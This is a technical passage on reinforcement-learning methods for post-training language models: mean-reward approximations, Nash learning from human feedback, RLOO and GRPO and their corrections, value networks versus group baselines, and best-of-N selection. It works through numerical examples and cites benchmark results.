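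The exact step would lower all three targets by 0.327. The mean-reward fit lowers each one in proportion to $\rho(y)$, so the response that gains the most probability has its target lowered the most. The mean reward is 1.23 after the step with the mean-reward fit, compared with 1.35 after the exact step.

Xu and colleagues prove that this solution maximises a different objective exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\, \chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

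The extra term is the χ² penalty that χPO adds to DPO to discourage large increases in any one probability. The developer fixes the penalty's weight in χPO, but here it depends on the step. Averaging the condition above over $\pi_t$ shows that $\lambda/\tau^2$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t+1})$, the divergence between the old policy and the new one, so the penalty is stronger when the policy moves further. In the example, its weight is 0.107, compared with 0.5 for χPO with the same KL penalty, and the resulting policy lies between the exact solution and χPO's.

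### Smaller steps for a weak policy

The difference from the exact step is greatest when the policy rarely succeeds. The table shows the solution for rewards of 0 and 1 with $\tau = 0.05$.

| Correct before the step | After the exact step | After the mean-reward step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 38% |
| 5% | over 99.99% | 74% |
| 20% | over 99.99% | 98.6% |

When $\tau$ is small compared with the success rate $p$, the mean-reward step multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by about $e^{-p/\tau}$, and the exact step multiplies it by about $e^{-1/\tau}/p$. The exact step is much better in theory, but a network trained on 16 responses cannot learn to go from 1% correct answers to 99.99%, and training it to do so makes the fit depend on which responses were sampled.

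In the earlier example with $p = 0.01$, the true mean reward divided by $\tau$ is 0.2. A group of 16 answers gives an estimate of 0 if none is correct and 1.25 if one is. At worst, the fit divides the probability of wrong answers by 3.5, compared with about 30 million when using the estimate of $\log Z$.

The advantage shrinks with more samples. Xu and colleagues find that the estimate of $Z$ becomes usable once a group has on the order of $1/p$ responses, or about 100 in this example. Beyond that point, the exact target has the smaller error bound. The mean-reward targets for correct answers also remain too high, however large the group. With enough data, the requirement that probabilities sum to one corrects this, but a small batch covers too few responses to enforce it well.

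### Scores and times

Xu and colleagues tested the update on mathematics problems, using automatic checks of the final answer as the reward. Each batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and the policy took 16 gradient steps per batch. They compared the update with GRPO on the same schedule and with an ordinary policy gradient that generated new responses for every gradient step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two American mathematics competitions, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

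| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean reward, τ = 0.005 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean reward, τ = 0.01 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean reward, τ = 0.02 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, GRPO | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
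| Qwen3-30B, mean reward, τ = 0.01 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, mean reward, τ = 0.1 | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |

The mean-reward update beat GRPO by 4 to 6 points on the smaller model and by 10 to 12 on the larger one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the differences in score between values of $\tau$ may be noise. On the smaller model, the policy gradient with fresh responses did about as well as the mean-reward update, which suggests that stale responses were GRPO's main problem there.

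GRPO is also known to be unstable on mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B. GSPO, a variant designed to fix this instability, averaged 44.0 on that model, the same as the mean-reward update, but 13.8 on the smaller model.

Training was 4.5 times as fast with the mean-reward update as with the policy gradient with fresh responses (0.0126 versus 0.0569 milliseconds per token). Nearly all of the time saved was in generation, which is more efficient in large batches. GRPO used equally large batches, so it should take about as long as the mean-reward update.

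The version that estimated $Z$ from the group was unstable and sometimes collapsed, even with a much larger $\tau$. This is the most direct evidence for the mean-reward approximation, because the two versions differ only in how they treat $Z$. A reward model's errors would be another reason to take conservative steps, but none of these runs used human preferences, so they do not measure whether such steps help with those errors.

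### How accurately each step must be solved

A sequence of approximate steps might build up errors that a single step would not show. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a sufficient condition for this not to happen. Over $T$ steps, the policy keeps nearly the same guarantee as with exact steps if the KL divergence between each new policy and its exact target is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\, C_{\text{base}}\, T^2 \log(eT)}$$

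For ten steps in the three-response example, this is about 0.00001. The mean-reward step at $\tau = 1$ differs from the exact step by 0.013, over a thousand times as much. A larger $\tau$ reduces the gap, but each step then changes the policy less, so more steps are needed.

The same paper assumes that the policy's log-probabilities and the rewards are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of the same fixed features. It then shows that, for each treatment of $Z$, the numbers of gradient steps and responses needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward grow at most as follows.

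| Treatment of Z | Gradient steps | Responses | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel it with pairs (REBEL) | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8-fold for both |
| Replace it with the mean reward | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11-fold for both |
| Estimate it from a group | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 8-fold and 16-fold |

REBEL has the best rates because its loss has no bias and needs no estimate of $Z$. These rates are upper bounds for a simplified model, however, so the true order could be different.

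The paper also gives a reason to update the reference policy rather than keep it fixed. It constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six responses on average to find a best one, yet ordinary policy-gradient training with a fixed reference takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At first, the policy shifts probability to fairly good responses, and the best response becomes extremely rare. The mean reward rises during this phase, then stalls. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this shift, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop it. Online DPO with a fixed reference has the same optimum and may have the same problem.

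If the reference moves, the policy can end up far from where it started even when the penalty is strong at every step. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend solving each small problem fairly well before moving the reference, and note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

### When no single reward fits the preferences

All the methods so far, apart from SPPO, assume that each response has a reward. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. No set of rewards can represent this cycle. Preference cycles can appear even if every annotator is consistent, because annotators can rank the responses differently.

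Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a game between two policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, the first player's score is

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

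The Nash equilibrium policy has the highest possible worst-case score against any opponent. That score is ½, so no other policy can beat it once the penalties are included. In the cyclic example, a policy that always answers A loses to C 80% of the time. A policy that chooses each response a third of the time wins half of all comparisons against any opponent, and it is the Nash policy if the reference is also uniform.

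For a fixed opponent, the best policy has the familiar exponential form, with win rates as the rewards. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Even with a known normalising constant, this formula would not give the answer directly, because the win rates on the right depend on $\pi^*$.

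The simplest way to look for $\pi^*$ is self-play. The policy generates two responses, a judge compares them, and a gradient step makes the winner more likely, subject to the KL penalty. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that self-play converges if $\beta$ is large enough. With a small $\beta$, the opponent can change so much at each step that an update that improves the policy against the old opponent does not improve it against the new one.

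### Nash Prox: a few gradient steps for each game

The proximal point method makes the game easier by adding a second penalty, towards the policy from the previous round, $\pi_k$. The next policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, is the equilibrium of

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu}\; P_\beta(\pi \succ \mu) - \frac{\beta}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \frac{\beta}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the second penalty. The total penalty has a weight of $\beta(1 + 1/\eta)$, which a developer can make large enough for self-play to be stable. As $\pi_k$ moves, the second penalty moves with it, while the first continues to hold the policy near the original reference. The sequence therefore ends at the equilibrium for the original $\beta$.

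Solving every game exactly would cost as much as solving the original one, but a limited number of gradient steps is enough. If the remaining error in each game, measured by the squared size of a gradient, is at most $\epsilon$, then after $k$ games

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \left(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^{-k} \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) + \frac{2\epsilon}{\beta^2}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the first term halves about every 14 games. The second term does not shrink with more games. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 200 times $\epsilon$, so a weak penalty requires more accurate inner solutions. A larger $\eta$ reduces the number of games but makes each one harder to solve.

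Tiapkin and colleagues prove that for a single prompt, with a separate parameter for each response, the total number of gradient steps, including inner steps, grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of comparisons as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance from an unbeatable score. For many prompts and a suitable network, the rates are $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^4$. The proof requires batches that grow during training and networks for which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, but it does not require a minimum $\beta$.

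Nash Prox is a practical version. Instead of starting a new game after a set number of steps, it keeps a target policy whose parameters $\theta'$ follow those of the trained policy:

$$\theta' \leftarrow (1 - \kappa)\, \theta' + \kappa\, \theta$$

A game then corresponds to about $1/\kappa$ gradient steps. At each step the policy writes two responses, and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides of

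$$\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right] + \frac{\beta}{\eta} \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y')}\right] = p - \tfrac12$$

where $p$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that $y$ wins. This is REBEL's regression with two reference points and a single comparison in place of the reward gap, so no normalising constant appears. With separate full-sized networks, Nash Prox stores 7 numbers per parameter: 4 for the policy and 1 each for the reference, the target and the judge. The convergence proof covers the version with distinct games, not the moving average.

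In artificial games with cyclic preferences, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than four alternatives over 25 random seeds, and online DPO diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues also tested the methods on language by training Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and using a separate 27-billion-parameter model to compare the results. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, 53.4% with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO, which uses a similar squared loss without the moving target. All three results are statistically significant.

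The narrow win over online DPO suggests that cycles matter less in ordinary chat preferences than in the artificial games. Online DPO also beat online IPO, even though only online IPO is designed to find a Nash equilibrium. The language experiments left out two other Nash methods, NashMD and EGPO, because the available implementations would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

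## RLOO and GRPO: training without a value network

The mirror-descent regressions need no value model, and developers can also train without one in ordinary policy-gradient methods. PPO uses the value model to judge whether a response did better than expected. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead sample several responses to each prompt and compare each one with the rest. By the earlier count for PPO, dropping the value model cuts the work per response from 10 forward passes to 6, and the stored numbers per parameter from 10 to 6.

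RLOO and GRPO need several responses per prompt, and they give every token in a response the same signal, whether or not it contributed to the result. Experiments on human preferences in 2024 favoured dropping the value network. Newer experiments on long reasoning and agent tasks suggest that a well-trained value network can still be worth the extra computation, mostly when batches are small.

### What the value network contributes

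The value $V(s_t)$ of an unfinished response is the average reward over all the ways the policy might continue it. A change in value from one token to the next shows whether that token helped:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward for that token, which is zero until the end apart from the KL penalty. PPO adds up these changes with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a method called generalised advantage estimation:

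$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem in half of its attempts. In one attempt, it sets up the problem correctly, then makes an error and states a wrong answer, so it receives a final reward of 0. Treating each stage as a single token gives these advantages.

| Stage | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
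| Correct set-up | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Error | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, most of the penalty falls on the error, but this depends entirely on the network's predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the value before the token, so the correct set-up gets the same penalty as the error, but a bad prediction only adds noise to the update without biasing its average.

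Long responses make $\lambda$ hard to choose. At 0.95, a common default, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. Accurate value predictions are also hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out that usually only the last token receives a reward score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a model writing a long chain of reasoning often revises what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response.

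### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs no value network. It uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the gradient of the mean reward into an average over sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

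A developer can therefore sample a response, multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, and update the policy's parameters in that direction. To include the KL penalty, the developer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward.

Subtracting a number $b$ from the reward leaves the average unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

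The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. But the baseline $b$ can greatly reduce the noise. In the three-response example, we can give each response its own parameter, called a logit, and make its probability proportional to the exponential of the logit. The variance of the gradient from one sampled response, summed over the three logits, is 0.82 without a baseline and 0.25 with the mean reward of 0.7 as the baseline. Adding 10 to every reward raises the variance without a baseline to 75, but with the mean reward as the baseline it stays at 0.25.

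### Leave-one-out: the other responses as the baseline

Nobody knows the true mean reward for a prompt, but other responses to the same prompt give an estimate. RLOO samples $k$ responses and compares each reward $r_i$ with the average of the other $k-1$:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

RLOO leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline is independent of that response and the gradient estimate is unbiased. Suppose four samples from the reference policy are A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2.

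| Response | Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| C | 2 | 0.333 | 1.667 |

The update averages the four gradients, weighted by these advantages, so it makes A less likely and C more likely. All four responses contribute, unlike in methods that train only on the best one.

The baseline is also subject to sampling noise. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) calculate that for a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of 50%, the baseline's standard error is 0.19 with 8 responses per prompt and 0.13 with 16. If the total number of responses is fixed, going from 8 to 16 per prompt halves the number of different prompts in a batch.

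### How far one gradient step goes

Even a noise-free gradient gives only a direction. In the three-response example, the derivative of the objective with respect to each logit is the response's probability times its advantage. This is −0.35 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C. The KL penalty contributes nothing yet because the policy still equals the reference. The table compares a step of size 1 with the exact solution at $\beta = 1$.

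| Policy | A | B | C | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| After one gradient step | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.867 |
| Optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 |

One step gains about half of the possible improvement in the objective, but moves C's probability less than a quarter of the way to its optimal value. Three steps of the same size bring the probability to 0.41, and five bring it to 0.48.

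A larger step does not solve the problem, because the gradient does not point straight at the optimum. A step of size 3 puts A at 0.174, close to its optimum, but raises B to 0.391, well above its optimum of 0.292. The exact solution raises C's logit by 2 relative to A's, regardless of how often the policy produces C. The gradient step raises it by 0.61, and would raise it by less if C were rarer, because the derivative for C is proportional to its probability. RLOO and GRPO reduce the compute each step needs, but they still leave most of the inner problem to later steps, and a good response that the policy seldom writes gains probability slowly.

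### GRPO and its corrections

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

In the four-sample example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.829, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. GRPO assigns each response's advantage to all of its tokens and then applies PPO's clipping. It usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

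Including a response's own reward in the mean makes the baseline depend on the response, which violates the condition for an unbiased estimate. But this only multiplies every RLOO advantage by $(k-1)/k$, or ¾ for four responses. The factor is the same for all prompts with the same group size, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing makes the size of a prompt's update scale with $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. A prompt with a 50% success rate then has about 5 times the influence of one with a 1% success rate, instead of about 25 times.

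Giving hard prompts more weight is not necessarily harmful. In the same paper's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one prompt could not interfere with learning another.

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with a learned reward model. Suppose four responses are about equally good and score 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The differences may be only error in the reward model, yet GRPO turns them into advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, which are as large as those for a prompt whose responses differ in quality.

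GRPO in its original form also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets 0.001. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers. This bias may account for part of the growth in response length that researchers had often taken as a sign of better reasoning.

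Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining accuracy. Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO except for the constant factor and the clipping. They also found the length division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so comparisons between PPO and GRPO may not show its effect.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a further distortion. If all responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 10%, this happens to 43% of groups of eight. In the remaining groups, the average baseline is 0.176 instead of 0.1. On average, the method therefore underestimates advantages in these groups on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

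It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice. Groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient, so leaving them out does not change the expected sum of the gradients. Without the division by the standard deviation, that expected sum is still proportional to the true gradient. Yang and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to hard prompts, improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks, but the improvement may come from that extra weight rather than from removing a bias in the update.

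### The cost of a group

Sampling in groups need not increase the total number of responses. A batch of 128 can hold one response to each of 128 prompts or four responses to each of 32, though the second batch covers fewer prompts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a batch size of 1,024, which is 16 questions per batch if the batch size counts responses. If the developer keeps all 128 prompts and samples four responses to each, the work rises from PPO's 10 forward passes per prompt to 24.

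Groups also take longer to complete, since the advantages can't be computed until the slowest response finishes. In the chat data described earlier, one response in twenty had at least 1,373 tokens. If lengths were independent, a group of four would include at least one such response 19% of the time, and a group of 16 would do so 56% of the time. Venkatraman and colleagues note that in asynchronous training this wait also makes the finished responses staler.

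### The 2024 comparisons with PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make the main case against the value network in RLHF in *Back to Basics*. They argue that PPO's designers had to control the noise of training a model starting from random parameters, whereas a language model starts RLHF already trained and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Since the reward model scores only finished responses, they treat the whole response as a single action.

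They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH). GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the reference summaries or the preferred responses in the data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
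| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with value network, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

In the two middle rows, a trained value network did no better as a baseline than a running average of past rewards, which takes almost no computation. In a separate test with PPO, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0, so relying more on the network's predictions made the results worse.

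The very low score for PPO on HH with Llama is weaker evidence. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, so that run may have had poor settings. The study also used GPT-4 instead of human judges and did not examine whether the policies exploited errors in the reward model.

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reported that RLOO used 50% to 70% less memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both gains are larger than the counts of passes and stored numbers predict, so other causes must contribute to each. One is probably the memory PPO needs for the value network's intermediate results. Another is that freed memory allows larger batches, which run more efficiently.

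With two responses per prompt, the larger model won 78.7% of comparisons on summaries, slightly more than the best result of Ahmadian and colleagues. But treating a response as one action caused a numerical problem. The software computes each token's probability once during generation and again during training, and the two values differ slightly with 16-bit numbers. These differences multiply over a whole response. In one ten-token example, the ratio of the response's two probabilities was 12.2 before any update, so clipping removed the entire response from the gradient. Clipping removed 20% to 40% of the batch in RLOO and about 3% in PPO, which clips token by token.

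### When a value network still pays

By 2026, developers were training many reasoning and agent systems without a value network (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026). Some of the evidence for this approach came from comparisons with badly tuned alternatives. In the *DeepSeek-R1* comparison on mathematics, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ did much worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda = 1$ did nearly as well. The developers still preferred GRPO because it takes less memory, computation and tuning.

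PPO can outperform GRPO when its value network is trained better. Developers usually initialize this network from the reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) explains that the resulting errors push the policy towards short outputs. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) first trains the value network on responses from a fixed policy, then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the network's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. With these changes, PPO clearly beat GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Removing either change lowered PPO's scores.

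*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's value networks distinguish good responses from bad ones but miss most changes in value within a response, which they would need to detect to assign credit to individual tokens. Such a network provides little more information than a group average but requires much more compute.

Extra information can make the value network's prediction easier. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the network information that the policy could not use, such as the reference answer or the other responses in the group with their rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, this does not bias the update as long as the information does not depend on the token in question. On a 4-billion-parameter model, training with the better-informed value network gave the highest reward in every setting. The ordinary value network beat the group mean on a mix of short reasoning puzzles,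 fell slightly behind on predicting program inputs and outputs, and did much worse on multi-turn Sudoku. The comparison matched the number of responses rather than the total computation, which favours the value networks.

A developer can also mix the two baselines:

$$b = (1 - w)\, b_{\text{LOO}} + w\, V$$

The weight $w$ starts at zero and follows whichever mixture best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. The mixture beat the ordinary value network on all four tasks tested, though the group mean alone did better on Sudoku. Mixing reduces the harm from an inaccurate value network, but it requires both the network and the group.

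### Batch size decides much of the contest

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. They measure how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ measures how well the method's average gradient lines up with the true one, and $\nu$ measures the noise. A value network with $\lambda < 1$ typically lowers both. Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$.

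Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. PPO has the higher cosine with 100 responses (0.46 versus 0.30), the two are equal at about 1,200, and GRPO has the higher cosine with 10,000 (0.95 versus 0.79). In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure these quantities, the noise rose steeply with the number of actions per attempt, so GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

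Their language-model runs follow the same pattern.

| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 responses | GRPO level or ahead at 1,024 and 4,096 |
| Computer terminal tasks, up to 65,536 tokens | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses | All within 0.6 points at 2,048 |

On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so generating fewer responses saved more time than the value network added. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

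These newer experiments mostly used automatic checks on answers, so they are only indirect evidence about training on human preferences. Ordinary chat responses are short, so they resemble the mathematics runs more than the terminal tasks. On mathematics, GRPO caught up with the PPO versions that relied least on the value network once batches reached 256 to 1,024 responses. A developer using smaller batches might therefore benefit from a value network. But Wei and colleagues gave their value network a reference answer and solution for each mathematics problem, which don't exist for a request for advice or a poem.

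## Best-of-N selection: sampling in place of gradient steps

Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. RLOO and GRPO also sample and score several responses, but they use the scores to compute gradients. Best-of-N selection requires no policy training, but every answer a user sees takes N generations instead of one.

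### The distribution that selection produces

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is $y$ or something worse exactly when all N draws score no higher than $y$. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

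In the three-response example with N = 4, best-of-N selects A only if all four draws are A, which has probability $0.5^4 = 0.063$. All four draws are A or B with probability $0.8^4 = 0.410$, so it selects B with probability $0.410 - 0.063 = 0.347$ and C with probability $1 - 0.410 = 0.590$. The table counts one forward pass to generate each response and one to score it.

| N | Forward passes | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N |
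|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 1.110 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.528 | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.164 | 0.832 | 1.828 | 1.069 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 1.972 | 1.470 | 1.835 |

The formula in the last column comes from a short argument. Line up all responses from worst to best, and give each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its reference probability. A draw from the reference policy is then a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points. That point has density $N u^{N-1}$ at position $u$, so its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

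$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Recording only which response the point falls in discards information. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

Many papers treated the formula as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved this. For N above 1, the formula is exact only if no single response has a positive probability, as in a continuous distribution. Long texts come close to meeting this condition. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula differs from the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. The formula is inaccurate when draws repeat. In the example, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 5 = 1.609$, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues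 found the formula clearly too high at N = 20 for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?".

Doubling N doubles the work but adds only about 0.69 to the bound on KL divergence once N is large. Best-of-N would need at least 1.8 trillion responses per prompt to match the KL divergence that PPO reached in the REBEL experiments.

### How close it comes to the exact optimum

The exact KL-regularised policy with the same divergence as best-of-4 has $\beta \approx 0.72$ and probabilities of 0.102, 0.245 and 0.652. Its mean reward is 1.550, against 1.528 for best-of-4. Best-of-4 returns both the worst and the best response less often than this policy does.

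This difference arises because best-of-N solves the same kind of problem for a different reward, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND*. If each response is individually very unlikely, selection multiplies its probability by about

$$N F(y)^{N-1} = N \exp\big((N-1)\log F(y)\big)$$

The best-of-N distribution is the exponential solution with $\log F(y)$, the log of the response's score percentile, as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. More likely responses need a correction to the reward of at most $\log N/(N-1)$. A response at the 10th percentile has a reward of −2.30, a median one −0.69 and the best one 0, so this objective penalises bad responses more than it separates good from excellent ones. It depends only on the order of the original scores, so stretching their scale has no effect.

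According to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), best-of-N can also approximate the optimum for the original reward under strong assumptions, with an effective $\beta$ that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{\log N}$. Squaring the number of samples therefore reduces $\beta$ by a factor of only about 1.4. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the best-of-N policy and the optimal policy become equivalent as responses get longer, again under simplifying assumptions.

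The gap nearly vanishes when measured by win rate instead of mean reward. In the example, best-of-4 beats a random reference response 77.3% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 77.2% for the exact policy with the same divergence. In general, the win rate of best-of-N is at most $N/(N+1)$, because the best of N draws is compared with a single draw.

A developer can get more reward from the same average number of draws by sampling until a response reaches a set score, instead of fixing N. Sampling until C appears takes five draws on average and gives a mean reward of 2, compared with 1.641 for best-of-5. However, its KL divergence is also higher, at 1.609 against 0.725, and Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N has the better win rate at a given divergence.

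### Training on the selected responses

Best-of-N selection takes extra compute for every answer. If the networks are the same size, best-of-16 takes 32 forward passes per answer, while a trained policy takes one. A PPO run that passes once over InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, with one update per response, takes about 310,000 forward passes. The extra passes for best-of-16 reach that total after 10,000 answers, so for a widely used model it makes sense to train the policy to imitate the selection.

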